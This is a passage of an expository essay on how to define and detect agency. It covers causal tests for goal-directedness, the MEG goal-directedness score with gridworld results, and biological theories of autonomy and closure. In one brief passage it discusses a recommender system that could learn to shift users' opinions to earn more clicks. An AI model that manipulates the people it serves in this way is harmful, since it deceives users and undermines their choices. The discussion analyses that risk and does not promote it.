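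So far the experiment shows that the mouse responds to the ice and to the cheese, but not which of them it cares about. Kenton and colleagues find out by cutting causal links. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, and it stops adjusting to the ice. Ending up in a particular square was therefore only a means of getting the cheese. $U$ affects nothing else in the model, so there is no further link to cut, and the mouse's response to where the cheese is placed counts as a response to something it wants for its own sake.

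A second cut guards against mistaking other responses to the ice for adaptation to consequences. For example, thick ice might chill the mouse's feet and make it veer left, whatever the result. To test for this, the experimenter places the mouse in a random square each time, regardless of what it chose. A mouse that cared only about consequences would then have no reason to respond to the ice, but a mouse with cold feet would still veer left.

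Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms terminal if it passes both tests. The policy must still respond when the variable that may be the goal no longer affects anything further along, and it must stop responding when the choice no longer affects anything. For the mouse, the arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ is terminal, but the arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ isn't.

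### From experiments to agents

For every ordered pair of variables, their first algorithm holds all other variables fixed, varies one member of the pair and draws an arrow to the other if it changes. The mouse model has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 pairs. The algorithm then performs the cuts to find which arrows between mechanisms are terminal. The second algorithm, agency identification, uses these arrows to label the variables. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism sends one out is a utility, something that a decision aims at. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or through one another, belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm returns one agent that decides $D$ in order to obtain $U$, and treats $X$ as part of the surroundings. If no mechanism responds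 to any other, it returns no agents. A third algorithm starts with a diagram of decisions and utilities and derives the arrows between mechanisms that it implies.

Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that the first two algorithms recover the correct decisions, utilities, causal arrows and grouping into agents if the system meets five assumptions.

1. Every group of decisions and utilities that causal paths join together belongs to a single agent, and contains at least one of each.
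2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, each agent chooses the best policy for its own expected utility in every situation, given what the other agents do.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies picks among them in a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

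The proof relies on every decision having a path to some utility of the same agent. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter set the mechanisms along this path so that the agent gets a utility of 1 if it chooses one option and 0 if it chooses the other. The second assumption implies that the agent chooses the option with utility 1. When the experimenter swaps the utilities, the agent switches options, so a terminal arrow appears.

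The second assumption is the strongest. It requires agents that always optimise and interventions that they can learn about, since an agent can't respond optimally to a change it hasn't noticed. Animals and trained networks don't satisfy it exactly. Kenton and colleagues therefore give weaker conditions under which the second algorithm still finds a decision, though it may also produce false positives. The model must include the utility or a variable on the path to it, this variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its policy, and the experimenter must have interventions that change which policy is best and that the agent can respond to. When a system doesn't respond, the experimenter can't immediately tell whether it is not an agent or is an agent that needed more time to learn. A response is better evidence than the lack of one, provided it disappears when the action no longer has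 any effect.

The first assumption rules out some realistic cases. In an assistance game, a robot and a person share one utility, but only the person knows their own preferences. The method counts the two as a single agent. In another example, one agent's choice affects its own payoff only through how a second agent adapts to the first agent's policy, and the method wrongly classifies the first agent as part of the environment. Kenton and colleagues think that the arrows between mechanisms are right in both cases, but that the second algorithm misinterprets them.

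A researcher can use the method to check a diagram of an AI system without running the experiments. One example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions using a critic's estimates of the reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues treat the actor and the critic as two agents with different utilities, because the actor follows the critic's estimates while the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Together they push the reward up. A modeller might reasonably draw only the critic as an agent, but would then conclude, wrongly according to Kenton and colleagues, that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward. In a model with fewer variables, the pair appears as one agent.

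Another example is a content recommendation system, which designers worried would learn to shift users' opinions to get more clicks. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. But if engineers build the model from past click data, a change in how users' opinions respond to recommendations changes the model, and therefore the reward and the system's policy. The original diagram did not show this dependence because it left out the arrows between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret the system as influencing the user in a goal-directed way.

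### Agents that include their makers

Humans pass the test easily because an experimenter can tell them that the consequences have changed. The rock fails it, which Kenton and colleagues consider an advantage over the method of Orseau and colleagues. That method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may classify accidental success as agency. They add that a system with a single yes-or-no choice leaves almost nothing for that method to compress, whereas their own test still works because even a very simple policy can change.

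Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, a trained policy generally isn't an agent, because after training it doesn't adapt when the consequences of its actions change. The training process is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues regard this result as an insight and not just an inconvenience, because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

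These verdicts make the agent much larger than the physical device. The agent consists of the thermostat and the people who designed it, so finding its boundary requires deciding how many of the people involved in the design to include. In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov expects most readers to find this strange because they think of agents as physical objects. The experiment also becomes harder. An engineer can retrain a policy in an altered environment, but nobody can ask the designers of an old thermostat to start again, so the verdict depends on a guess about what they would have done.

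An experimenter can apply the method without seeing a specification, so in that sense it doesn't rely on designer-assigned goals. The recommender shows that it can find influences the designers believed they had ruled out. But the thermostat passes only because its designers would have responded, and they would have responded because they wanted warm rooms. In this case the experimenter has found the designers' goal by experiment instead of reading it in their notes. The training of a policy is similar, since what adapts is a procedure that people set up to increase a reward they chose. A bacterium has no designer, but if it kept swimming up a nutrient gradient after this had stopped bringing it food, its agency would depend on evolution as the thermostat's depends on its designers.

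Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, accepted something like this in the comments under a post by Kenton and colleagues. He counted a spinal reflex as a decision by evolution, because people who had evolved under other conditions would have other reflexes, and he wrote that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He distinguished these cases from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. He called his thoughts on this half-developed. The distinction matters a good deal in a search for agents without designer-assigned goals, because a system's behaviour is evidence about the system itself, rather than its makers, if it adapts after they have finished with it.

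Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. The definition works well once someone has sorted the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come with their variables already sorted. To find a policy in a brain, a researcher would have to know what counts as a policy and what in the brain represents the effects of acting. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the paper showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

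Everitt replied that repetition gives a natural way to sort them, and pointed to an example in an appendix to the paper. A program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a payout. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first, and what it won depends on how the machines pay out. If the modeller leaves out the first round's choice and winnings, an arrow remains from the payout mechanism to the later policy. Merging the two rounds then gives the same arrow between mechanisms as in the mouse example. The modeller has assumed only that the game repeats and that the program learns from round to round.

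This answers Carey for systems that learn slowly, over many similar trials. It works less well for a person who reads a notice that the ice has melted and immediately changes plan. Leventov makes this criticism, arguing that agents capable of reflection can switch policy after a single event and that other agents will take this into account. A modeller can always describe the person as having one fixed policy that includes a response to notices. Under that description, the policy has not adapted, so whether the person passes the test depends on where the modeller draws the line between a policy and its inputs.

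The test also takes a lot of computation. Zachary Kenton estimated in the comments that its running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this seems to count only the pairs of variables. For each pair, the algorithm may have to try every combination of values of all the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Everitt didn't think this mattered much. He described the work's main value as conceptual, since an experiment that is possible in principle helps people reason clearly even if nobody runs it. Leventov disputed the paper's claim to provide a valid way to discover agents from empirical data.

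### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, proposes replacing the yes-or-no test with a number. It draws on Dennett's idea that an observer may ascribe a goal when doing so helps to predict behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the one that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise. MEG scores a policy by how much better the observer predicts it by assuming that it pursues a certain utility than by assuming that it acts at random.

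The observer needs to know what behaviour to expect from a system that pursues the utility, perhaps not very competently. For every average level of utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy means assuming nothing about the system except how well it does. Among these model policies, written $\pi^{\text{maxent}}$, they pick the one that best predicts the actual policy $\pi$:

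$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over all the decisions. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm is higher when the model gives a higher probability to what the system does, and the second subtracts the score of a uniform guess over the options.

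Their mouse differs from the one on the ice. It can see the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side, and it doesn't slip. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and assign a utility of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. For a single decision, the model policies choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ is a number that describes how rational the mouse is. At $\beta = 0$ the model chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the better option more and more reliably. The best prediction comes from the model that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, for which $\beta = \log 2$, or about 0.69. With natural logarithms, the calculation is

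$$\mathrm{MEG} = (0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2) - \log 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities would not change these scores, because $\beta$ would halve to compensate. Longer tasks allow higher scores, because each additional decision can provide more evidence.

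A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues reason that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They add that anyone who prefers to call this negative goal-directedness can multiply the score by −1.

When the observer doesn't know what the system might want, the method searches a class of utilities and reports the highest score. If the only question is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the class contains three distinct possibilities: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent. For larger problems, a neural network represents the utility, and the search adjusts the network to improve the predictions. This search can get stuck before it finds the best utility, so the score it reports is a lower bound on the true maximum.

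A theorem in the paper shows that if a system's actions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent with goals for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer needn't wait a week to detect its goal-directedness. However, the score doesn't distinguish means from ends in these cases, whereas Kenton and colleagues could do so by cutting links.

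### What the scores showed in a small world

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. A simulated walker starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one extra square up. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

In the first experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the walker's policy worse by replacing a growing share of its moves with random ones. Its score for the true reward was 2.4 with a tenth of the moves random, 0.20 with half and 0.008 with nine tenths. The search over unknown utilities gave 26.1, 2.9 and 0.091 for the same policies. Both scores fall towards zero, as they should, but the true-reward score is low even for the best of these policies, given that an optimal policy's was 37.8 in the second experiment.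 The model policies may be part of the reason. They make serious mistakes rarely and harmless ones often, whereas the experimenters inserted random moves at the same rate everywhere, including at the edge of the cliff.

In the second experiment, the walker always acted optimally, and the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

| Length of the goal region (squares) | MEG for the true reward | MEG, utility unknown |
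|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues write that the score for the true reward fell as the task became easier because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate effort. The figures mostly show this fall, though the score rises again at the last step. The other column barely changes. The walker heads for the nearest part of the goal region, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. When the goal was a single square, the search scored lower than the true reward, which can happen because the search gives only a lower bound. This was a small test, run on a laptop, but it bears directly on goals that nobody assigned. With a large goal region, the goal that best explained the walker's behaviour was narrower than the one the designers had specified,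 even though the walker was doing exactly what they had rewarded.

### Where the two methods disagree

MacDermott and colleagues criticise the earlier method for not specifying what makes a variable a mechanism. Their mouse example has essentially the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice, but their model has no mechanism variables, so the earlier algorithm finds no agent in it. They also object to the earlier method's assumption that some variables in the world are the agent's utilities. They treat a utility as a hypothesis that the observer adds to the model. They prefer a score that comes in degrees and an algorithm that people can run in practice.

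The first of these criticisms is serious, and it repeats Carey's. But without the mechanism variables, the measure no longer tests whether the policy would change if its consequences did. A mouse with the fixed rule "go where the cheese is" gets the top score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, even if it would keep following the rule after the cheese had become poisonous. So does a working thermostat, relative to the goal of keeping a room warm. Even the rock can score 0.69 if a modeller lists "stay" and "move" as its options and "block the water" as its goal, since staying is the only optimal choice. The measure compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing, but a rule such as "always stay" beats random guessing just as easily, as "always go right" did in the corridor. The modeller also chooses which options to list.

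MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that their score describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar surroundings may also be a by-product of the goal the system really pursues. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could be used to distinguish the two goals, but leave combining the methods to future work. Their method already requires some access to the environment, because the observer can't calculate the score from recorded behaviour alone and has to find out how other policies would perform.

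In later work, Abel and colleagues mention maximum entropy as the standard way to narrow down the rewards that might explain a system, and treat such principles as part of the reference frame. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model performs a task with how well it could have performed it by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it used them fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks may fail to build the tallest tower and still score 1 if it made full use of the abilities it has. Unlike MEG, this separates how fully a model uses its abilities from how good they are. But the experimenter chooses the task, so the score measures how far a system pursues a goal it was given and can't be used to discover goals that nobody assigned.

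A general definition is still missing. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, says the field needs, among other things, precise definitions of goals and beliefs that would let people measure whether an AI system has either. It notes that researchers can meanwhile measure the difficulty of the tasks a system completes about half the time, which tracks agency through the system's behavior without defining a goal.

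## Agency as self-maintaining organisation

Theorists of biological autonomy explain agency by a system's need to maintain itself. They hold that a system that must act to continue existing has a goal of its own, regardless of who built it or whether an observer finds it useful to treat it as an agent. In ordinary conditions, a bacterium must keep acting because its chemical reactions constantly repair and replace the parts that make those reactions possible, and the parts decay if the reactions stop. A thermostat has no such need, and will probably still work after ten years disconnected in a drawer.

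### From autopoiesis to autonomy

In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that all living things share a form of organisation, which they named autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, including the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and these components keep the network running. For example, a cell's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the ingredients of metabolism together. A car factory isn't autopoietic, since it produces cars and relies on outsiders to build and repair it.

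Maturana and Varela did not at first connect this organisation with goals. *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* (Cummins, 2014) quotes a passage in which they call living systems "purposeless" and treat aims as part of an observer's description. Later writers in this tradition, including Varela, argued that organisms do have purposes of their own.

In 1979 Varela extended the idea beyond the chemistry of the cell. He found a similar circular pattern in the nervous and immune systems, and hinted that conversations might have it too. He called this pattern organisational closure, which requires the processes in a system to keep one another going but not to produce one another's parts.

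*The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012), named after a school of cognitive science that grounds the mind in the activity of the living body, describes a procedure for testing closure. A scientist picks out some processes, interferes with each in turn and watches the others. Turning down a thermostat makes a room cooler but doesn't end temperature regulation, so Di Paolo and Thompson call the effect contextual. Unplugging the air conditioner does end it, so the air conditioner's operation enables the regulation, and the scientist draws an arrow from the operation to the regulation. A set of processes is closed if every process in it has an arrow from another member and an arrow to another member.

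A cell has many such arrows. Its membrane enables its metabolism by keeping the catalysts from drifting away, and its metabolism enables the membrane by producing what repairs it. The cell still needs things from outside. Plants can't photosynthesise without sunlight, for instance, but the sun would shine without plants, so the sun isn't part of the closed network.

Some closed networks are trivial. In a grid like the Game of Life, each cell in a stable pattern may keep its state only because its neighbours keep theirs, yet nothing in the grid has to do work to persist. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require the network to be precarious, meaning that each process would stop without the network's support. A system that is both closed and precarious is autonomous. Its parts are always decaying, and it lasts only as long as they compensate for one another's decay.

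An autonomous system might still survive only while conditions happen to suit it. Di Paolo (2005) addressed this problem in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* by introducing adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether conditions are getting better or worse for its survival and regulates itself accordingly. For example, a bacterium is adaptive if it swims away from a poison before the poison destroys anything vital.

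### Three conditions for an agent

Barandiaran and colleagues built their definition of agency on these ideas. They require an agent to have individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and regard the three together as sufficient.

On the self-maintenance view, a system has individuality if it distinguishes itself from its surroundings. This is partly because, if an observer had to draw the distinction, another observer would be needed to distinguish the first, and so on endlessly. Physical attachment isn't enough for individuality. Gears and hooks hold a clock together, but which parts belong to the clock depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. A robot is also held together by bolts, and a designer judges whether it performs well. A cell, by contrast, continually rebuilds itself and its membrane. In doing so, it also determines which features of its surroundings matter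 to it, since only some chemicals can feed or harm it.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its own activity. This is hard to define, and Barandiaran and colleagues reject two definitions before offering their own. The first treats whichever side supplies the energy as the source. It excludes a bird steering a glide on the wind, which is surely acting even though it supplies very little energy. The second uses statistics to find the side whose changes tend to come first and predict the other's. Without a large sample of nearly identical falls, such measures would probably miss the difference between diving off a cliff and falling off it, because the two movements differ only for a split second at the start.

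They conclude that an agent needn't dominate the interaction as long as it can modulate the conditions under which the interaction takes place. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $E$ the state of its environment and $Q$ the set of conditions and constraints on how the two affect each other. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

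The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical, since each side changes in a way that depends on both. The equation for $p$ breaks the symmetry, because the state of the system alters $p$, which is some of the conditions in $Q$, over an interval of time $T$. The environment typically doesn't alter these conditions, although it may by accident. The diver starts on solid ground, and a few muscle movements, which are changes in $S$, alter the conditions so drastically that the diver goes into free fall. The same movements well back from the edge would produce only a hop, because the rest of $Q$ would be different.

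Sugar passing through a cell membrane makes a simpler illustration. Suppose that the spaces inside and outside the cell have equal volumes and sugar concentrations $S$ and $E$, and that sugar flows from the higher concentration to the lower:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k(E-S), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -k(E-S).$$

If $S$ is 2, $E$ is 10 and $k$ is 0.1 per minute, the concentration inside rises by 0.8 a minute. While $k$ stays fixed, the exchange is passive. Now suppose the cell closes half of its channels once it has enough sugar. This halves $k$ to 0.05, so at the same concentrations the concentration inside would rise by 0.4 a minute. The state of the cell has changed a condition of the exchange, as the equation for $p$ requires.

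Agency requires normativity because a system can modulate its interactions pointlessly. An agent has to modulate them to satisfy a norm, and the norm must come from the agent or be one it has made its own, as people do with social norms. In a cell, the norm comes from the cell's own organisation, because the reactions have to proceed in certain ways or the cell will cease to exist. Barandiaran and colleagues reserve "regulation" for modulation that serves a norm.

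### Five cases

They apply the conditions to five examples, only one of which is an agent.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
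| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it along a chemical gradient | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The gas has no identity of its own because only the container holds it together. The cell maintains itself, and osmosis may happen to bring its contents into a healthy balance, but the cell's organisation doesn't control the flow. A tremor comes from the person's own body and uses its energy, but doesn't serve any of the person's norms. When a cat pulls her kitten close, she keeps its temperature within the range it needs to live. This meets one of the kitten's own norms, but the mother brings it about. The same applies to a patient on an operating table.

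Cummins thinks these verdicts depend on how the observer frames each case. If the system is the whole family of cats, the source of the warming lies inside it, and all three conditions seem to hold. He concedes that a cat family may be a poor candidate for autonomy, which would weaken his example. The closure test suggests that it is, because the dependence is one-way. Young kittens can't live without their mother, but she can live without them.

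Cummins also objects that a tremor is produced by a smaller system within the body that has slipped from rest into oscillation, not by the whole body. He may be right about the physiology, but the smaller system wouldn't be an agent either unless its shaking served some norm of its own. His objection therefore changes which system the table should describe, but not the table's final column.

The bacterium's entry specifies that its metabolism guides it. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, biologists for decades studied chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria along chemical gradients, as if a hungry bacterium and a full one would swim the same way. Experiments on some species contradict this assumption. These bacteria aren't attracted to chemicals that excite the same sensors as a food but can't serve as food. If experimenters block a bacterium's ability to metabolise one attractant, it stops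 swimming towards that attractant but still pursues others. When another usable food is already present, it stops pursuing any of the attractants studied. Matthew Egbert and colleagues reproduced several of these effects in a computer model in which a simple metabolism, a cycle of reactions that sustain one another, influences how the bacterium swims.

Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, a bacterium with a fixed response would owe its agency to evolution, but the bacteria in these experiments adjust their responses within their lifetimes.

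The theory's implications are less clear for a bacterium that follows a fixed rule. Its swimming would still help keep it alive, but Barandiaran and colleagues remark in a footnote that a subsystem which follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the agent acts on the agent like an external constraint. They think genuine regulation has to emerge from the system as a whole, and they leave open how to treat reflexes, which work independently of the rest of the organism but still benefit it.

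In real bacteria, the rule that links sensing to swimming depends on the same metabolism that builds the sensor and the flagella, and an experimenter can discover this without knowing the bacteria's history. Cummins complains that discussions of agency keep returning to a simplified bacterium with one sensor, two ways of swimming and a rule that links them. He is right that, viewed as a mechanism, this simplified bacterium can be distinguished from a designed machine only by knowing its history.

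### The definition, and a loop to try it on

The conditions describe what an agent must be like. Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to describe an organisation that would produce these features, without using the word "agent" or presupposing the concept. Their two-part definition applies to a system and one particular way it interacts with its environment.

1. The system is autonomous and open to its environment:
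   - 1.1. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other member and enables at least one other. Any of them would tend to run down if cut off from the network.
   - 1.2. Its environment is the set of processes outside the network that can affect the system and that the system affects.
   - 1.3. It depends on certain conditions, which the system itself specifies and which depend in turn on the environment.
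2. The system modulates the interaction adaptively:
   - 2.1. It alters the constraints that determine how it and the environment affect each other.
   - 2.2. The alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

Clause 1.1 provides individuality. The norms come from the ways that internal or external changes could make the network fail. Part 2 provides the asymmetry and links it to the norms by requiring that the modulation help sustain the system. In the shorter version, an agent regulates its interactions according to norms set by its viability conditions, the conditions under which it continues to exist.

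An example shows how the clauses determine a boundary. Suppose an observer has identified six processes, labelled A to F (unrelated to the letters in the equations). A sustains B, B sustains C and C sustains A, and each of the three would run down without the others. D feeds A but needs none of the other processes, as sunlight feeds a plant. E is a by-product of C that sustains nothing, such as a waste gas that drifts away. F and the loop affect each other, but F would persist on its own, as the acidity of the water around a cell might.

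| Process | Would stop without the loop | Sustains the loop | Part of the system | Environment under clause 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | no | no, because the system doesn't affect it |
| E | yes | no | no | no, because it doesn't affect the system |
| F | no | no, only alters it | no | yes |

The three processes in the loop belong to the system, as expected. The last column is stranger because clause 1.2, read literally, excludes sunlight from a plant's environment. Barandiaran and colleagues probably didn't mean this. When they comment on the definition, they describe environmental processes that the network depends on but that don't depend on it, "although they might be affected by it". That description includes D. They could repair the clause by requiring only that an outside process affect the system or be affected by it, and E would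 then count as part of the environment too.

The boundary also changes with the definition of dependence. In the closure procedure, one process depends on another only if the first stops without the second. F doesn't stop without the loop, so it stays outside the boundary. If being altered by another process were enough for dependence, F and the loop would depend on each other, and the water's acidity would be part of the cell.

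Barandiaran and colleagues use the word more loosely, however. For them, one process can depend on another for materials or energy, or for its stability around a particular state. Suppose the cell's waste keeps the water at a certain acidity, and the cell's reactions work only at that level. The observer could describe F as "the water has some acidity", which would remain true without the cell, or as "the water stays at this acidity", which wouldn't. Under the second description, F and the loop depend on each other, so F becomes part of the system although nothing in the water has changed. The boundary therefore depends on how specifically the observer describes each process.

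Precariousness requires a further test. Suppose C ordinarily needs B because A uses up everything D supplies, but C could live on D's supply if A and B were both gone. An observer who stopped B would see C stop and would draw an arrow. Yet C can survive the removal of the rest of the network, so it isn't precarious by Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. To find this out, the observer has to remove A and B together rather than one at a time.

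### Constraints that maintain one another

Loops of processes are common outside biology. Water evaporates from the sea and forms clouds, clouds produce rain, rain fills rivers and rivers run into the sea. Each process would eventually stop without the others, so the water cycle seems to satisfy clause 1.1, though it is odd to call it an individual. It presumably wouldn't count as an agent, because it doesn't regulate its interactions to keep itself going.

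Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, set out to distinguish biological closure from cycles of this kind. They separate processes, in which something changes or gets used up, from constraints. A constraint influences a process, and the features through which it does so stay the same for as long as the process takes. Blood vessels, for example, direct oxygen to the neighbourhood of every cell, where otherwise it would only diffuse, and their shape doesn't change during the journey. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and returns to its original form when the reaction is over.

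Whether something is a constraint depends on the time scale. Over months, blood vessels grow and enzymes fall apart, so something has to rebuild or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the other constrains the process that produces or repairs it. Enzymes provide an example:

$$\text{amino acids} \xrightarrow{\ \text{ribosomes, messenger RNA}\ } \text{enzyme}, \qquad \text{starting material} \xrightarrow{\ \text{enzyme}\ } \text{product}.$$

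Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, assemble the enzyme according to a sequence in messenger RNA, and neither the ribosomes nor the RNA is used up. Both constrain the production of the enzyme, which in turn constrains the reaction it catalyses. Closure of constraints holds when each constraint in a set depends directly on another member and helps to produce or maintain another member. Montévil and Mossio also require that the set can't be split into two closed sets, so that the definition picks out one system.

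In the water cycle, clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another but don't constrain one another. The ground and the sun constrain the flow of water but don't need the water cycle to maintain them. In a simpler case, an inclined plane guides a ball rolling down it, but the rolling does nothing to preserve the plane.

The change from processes to constraints excludes the can-collecting robot. If its battery runs down, its computer stops, so it can't drive and therefore can't reach the charger. Its computing, driving and charging seem to form a precarious loop, with the electricity supply in the place of D. But the wheels, wiring and program that shape these processes came from a factory. The robot doesn't repair them, and a flat battery leaves them intact. Montévil and Mossio observe that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes it apart. By their standard the robot isn't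 closed, and its trips to the charger don't give it a norm of its own.

Barandiaran and colleagues would also exclude the robot, though for a different reason. They write that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if the only norms it satisfies come from outside, and give optimisation of an externally fixed function as an example. Reinforcement learning with a human-chosen reward fits this description. Finding the maximum reward would not be evidence of agency in their sense, however flexible the behaviour.

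Montévil and Mossio illustrate closure with five constraints arranged like the processes A to E. Three of them maintain one another, a fourth contributes to the three without depending on them, and the fifth depends on them without contributing. Only the three belong to the system, and everything else, especially whatever interacts with the system, belongs to the environment. Unlike clause 1.2, they therefore count the equivalents of both D and E as environment.

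This works well with five constraints, but nobody has a complete list of the constraints in a mammal. They range from nerve signals lasting a fraction of a second to bone upkeep over much of a lifetime. Montévil and Mossio therefore ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in whatever description is available. This rule prevents biologists from treating a few interlocking parts of an organism as a system in their own right.

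The rule creates a problem when organisms depend on one another, since the largest closed set may then contain several of them. Montévil and Mossio's requirement of direct dependence partly solves this. They imagine a group in which some people hunt and others cook. Everybody needs the hunters, but cooking comes between the hunt and the meal, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect and the group doesn't merge into a single closed system. They admit that the case needs a more detailed description. Organisms that depend on each other directly need separate treatment, because the criterion would otherwise imply that most organisms aren't closed systems.

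### Agents without a metabolism

Barandiaran and colleagues use the cell as their clearest example of autonomy, but their 2009 definition doesn't mention chemistry or include anything specific to cells. The processes in the network may be chemical reactions, tissues, patterns of brain activity, loops of movement and sensation, or social habits. Life is sufficient for agency whenever a living thing has to regulate its interactions, but Barandiaran and colleagues don't think it is necessary.

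Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that the need to maintain habits, coherent behaviour and psychological stability can govern an agent's actions just as the need to stay alive can. For example, someone who walks to a café every morning reinforces the habit each time, and the habit fades if they stop. Suppose the walk leads to coffee, the coffee to an hour of reading, and the wish to finish the book to another walk the next day. Each habit then helps to sustain the others, and each might lapse if the others did. If the usual road is closed and the person finds another route, they have changed how they interact with the town in a way that preserves the pattern. The norm here is to continue a way of life, and it has little to do with the person's survival.

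This lets them deal with behaviour that does nothing for survival. Cummins points out that going to a film, playing tennis and voting make little sense as services to the body, although people clearly do these things for reasons. If metabolism were the only source of norms, a theorist would have to show that every such action helps to keep the body alive, or deny that it is an action. A smoker's habits are even harder to explain this way, because they sustain themselves while harming the body.

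Other theorists of autonomy tie agency more closely to living matter. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno restrict minimal autonomous agents to chemical systems that actively control their own boundary conditions to maintain themselves. In their view, a cell is the source of its actions because it captures energy and channels it into work that maintains the means of channelling energy. The philosopher Hans Jonas similarly argued that an engine burns fuel and remains the same engine, whereas an organism also uses food to replace its own parts. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider it highly unlikely that closure exists outside biology. They allow that ecosystems and partnerships between species might have it, and regard as controversial simpler forms of self-determination, such as those in physical systems that organise themselves while energy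 flows through them.

The disagreement is about how much a system has to maintain. A habit needs a brain, and the brain's metabolism continues whether or not the habit does. A defender of the narrower view can argue that the habit depends on the organism to persist, so very little is at risk for the habit itself. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the pattern of behaviour would still disappear if it stopped sustaining itself, and that this is the relevant loss when the question is about the pattern. Their requirement that an agent's identity be at risk "at the proper level" fits this reply, but their definition provides no way to tell which level is proper.

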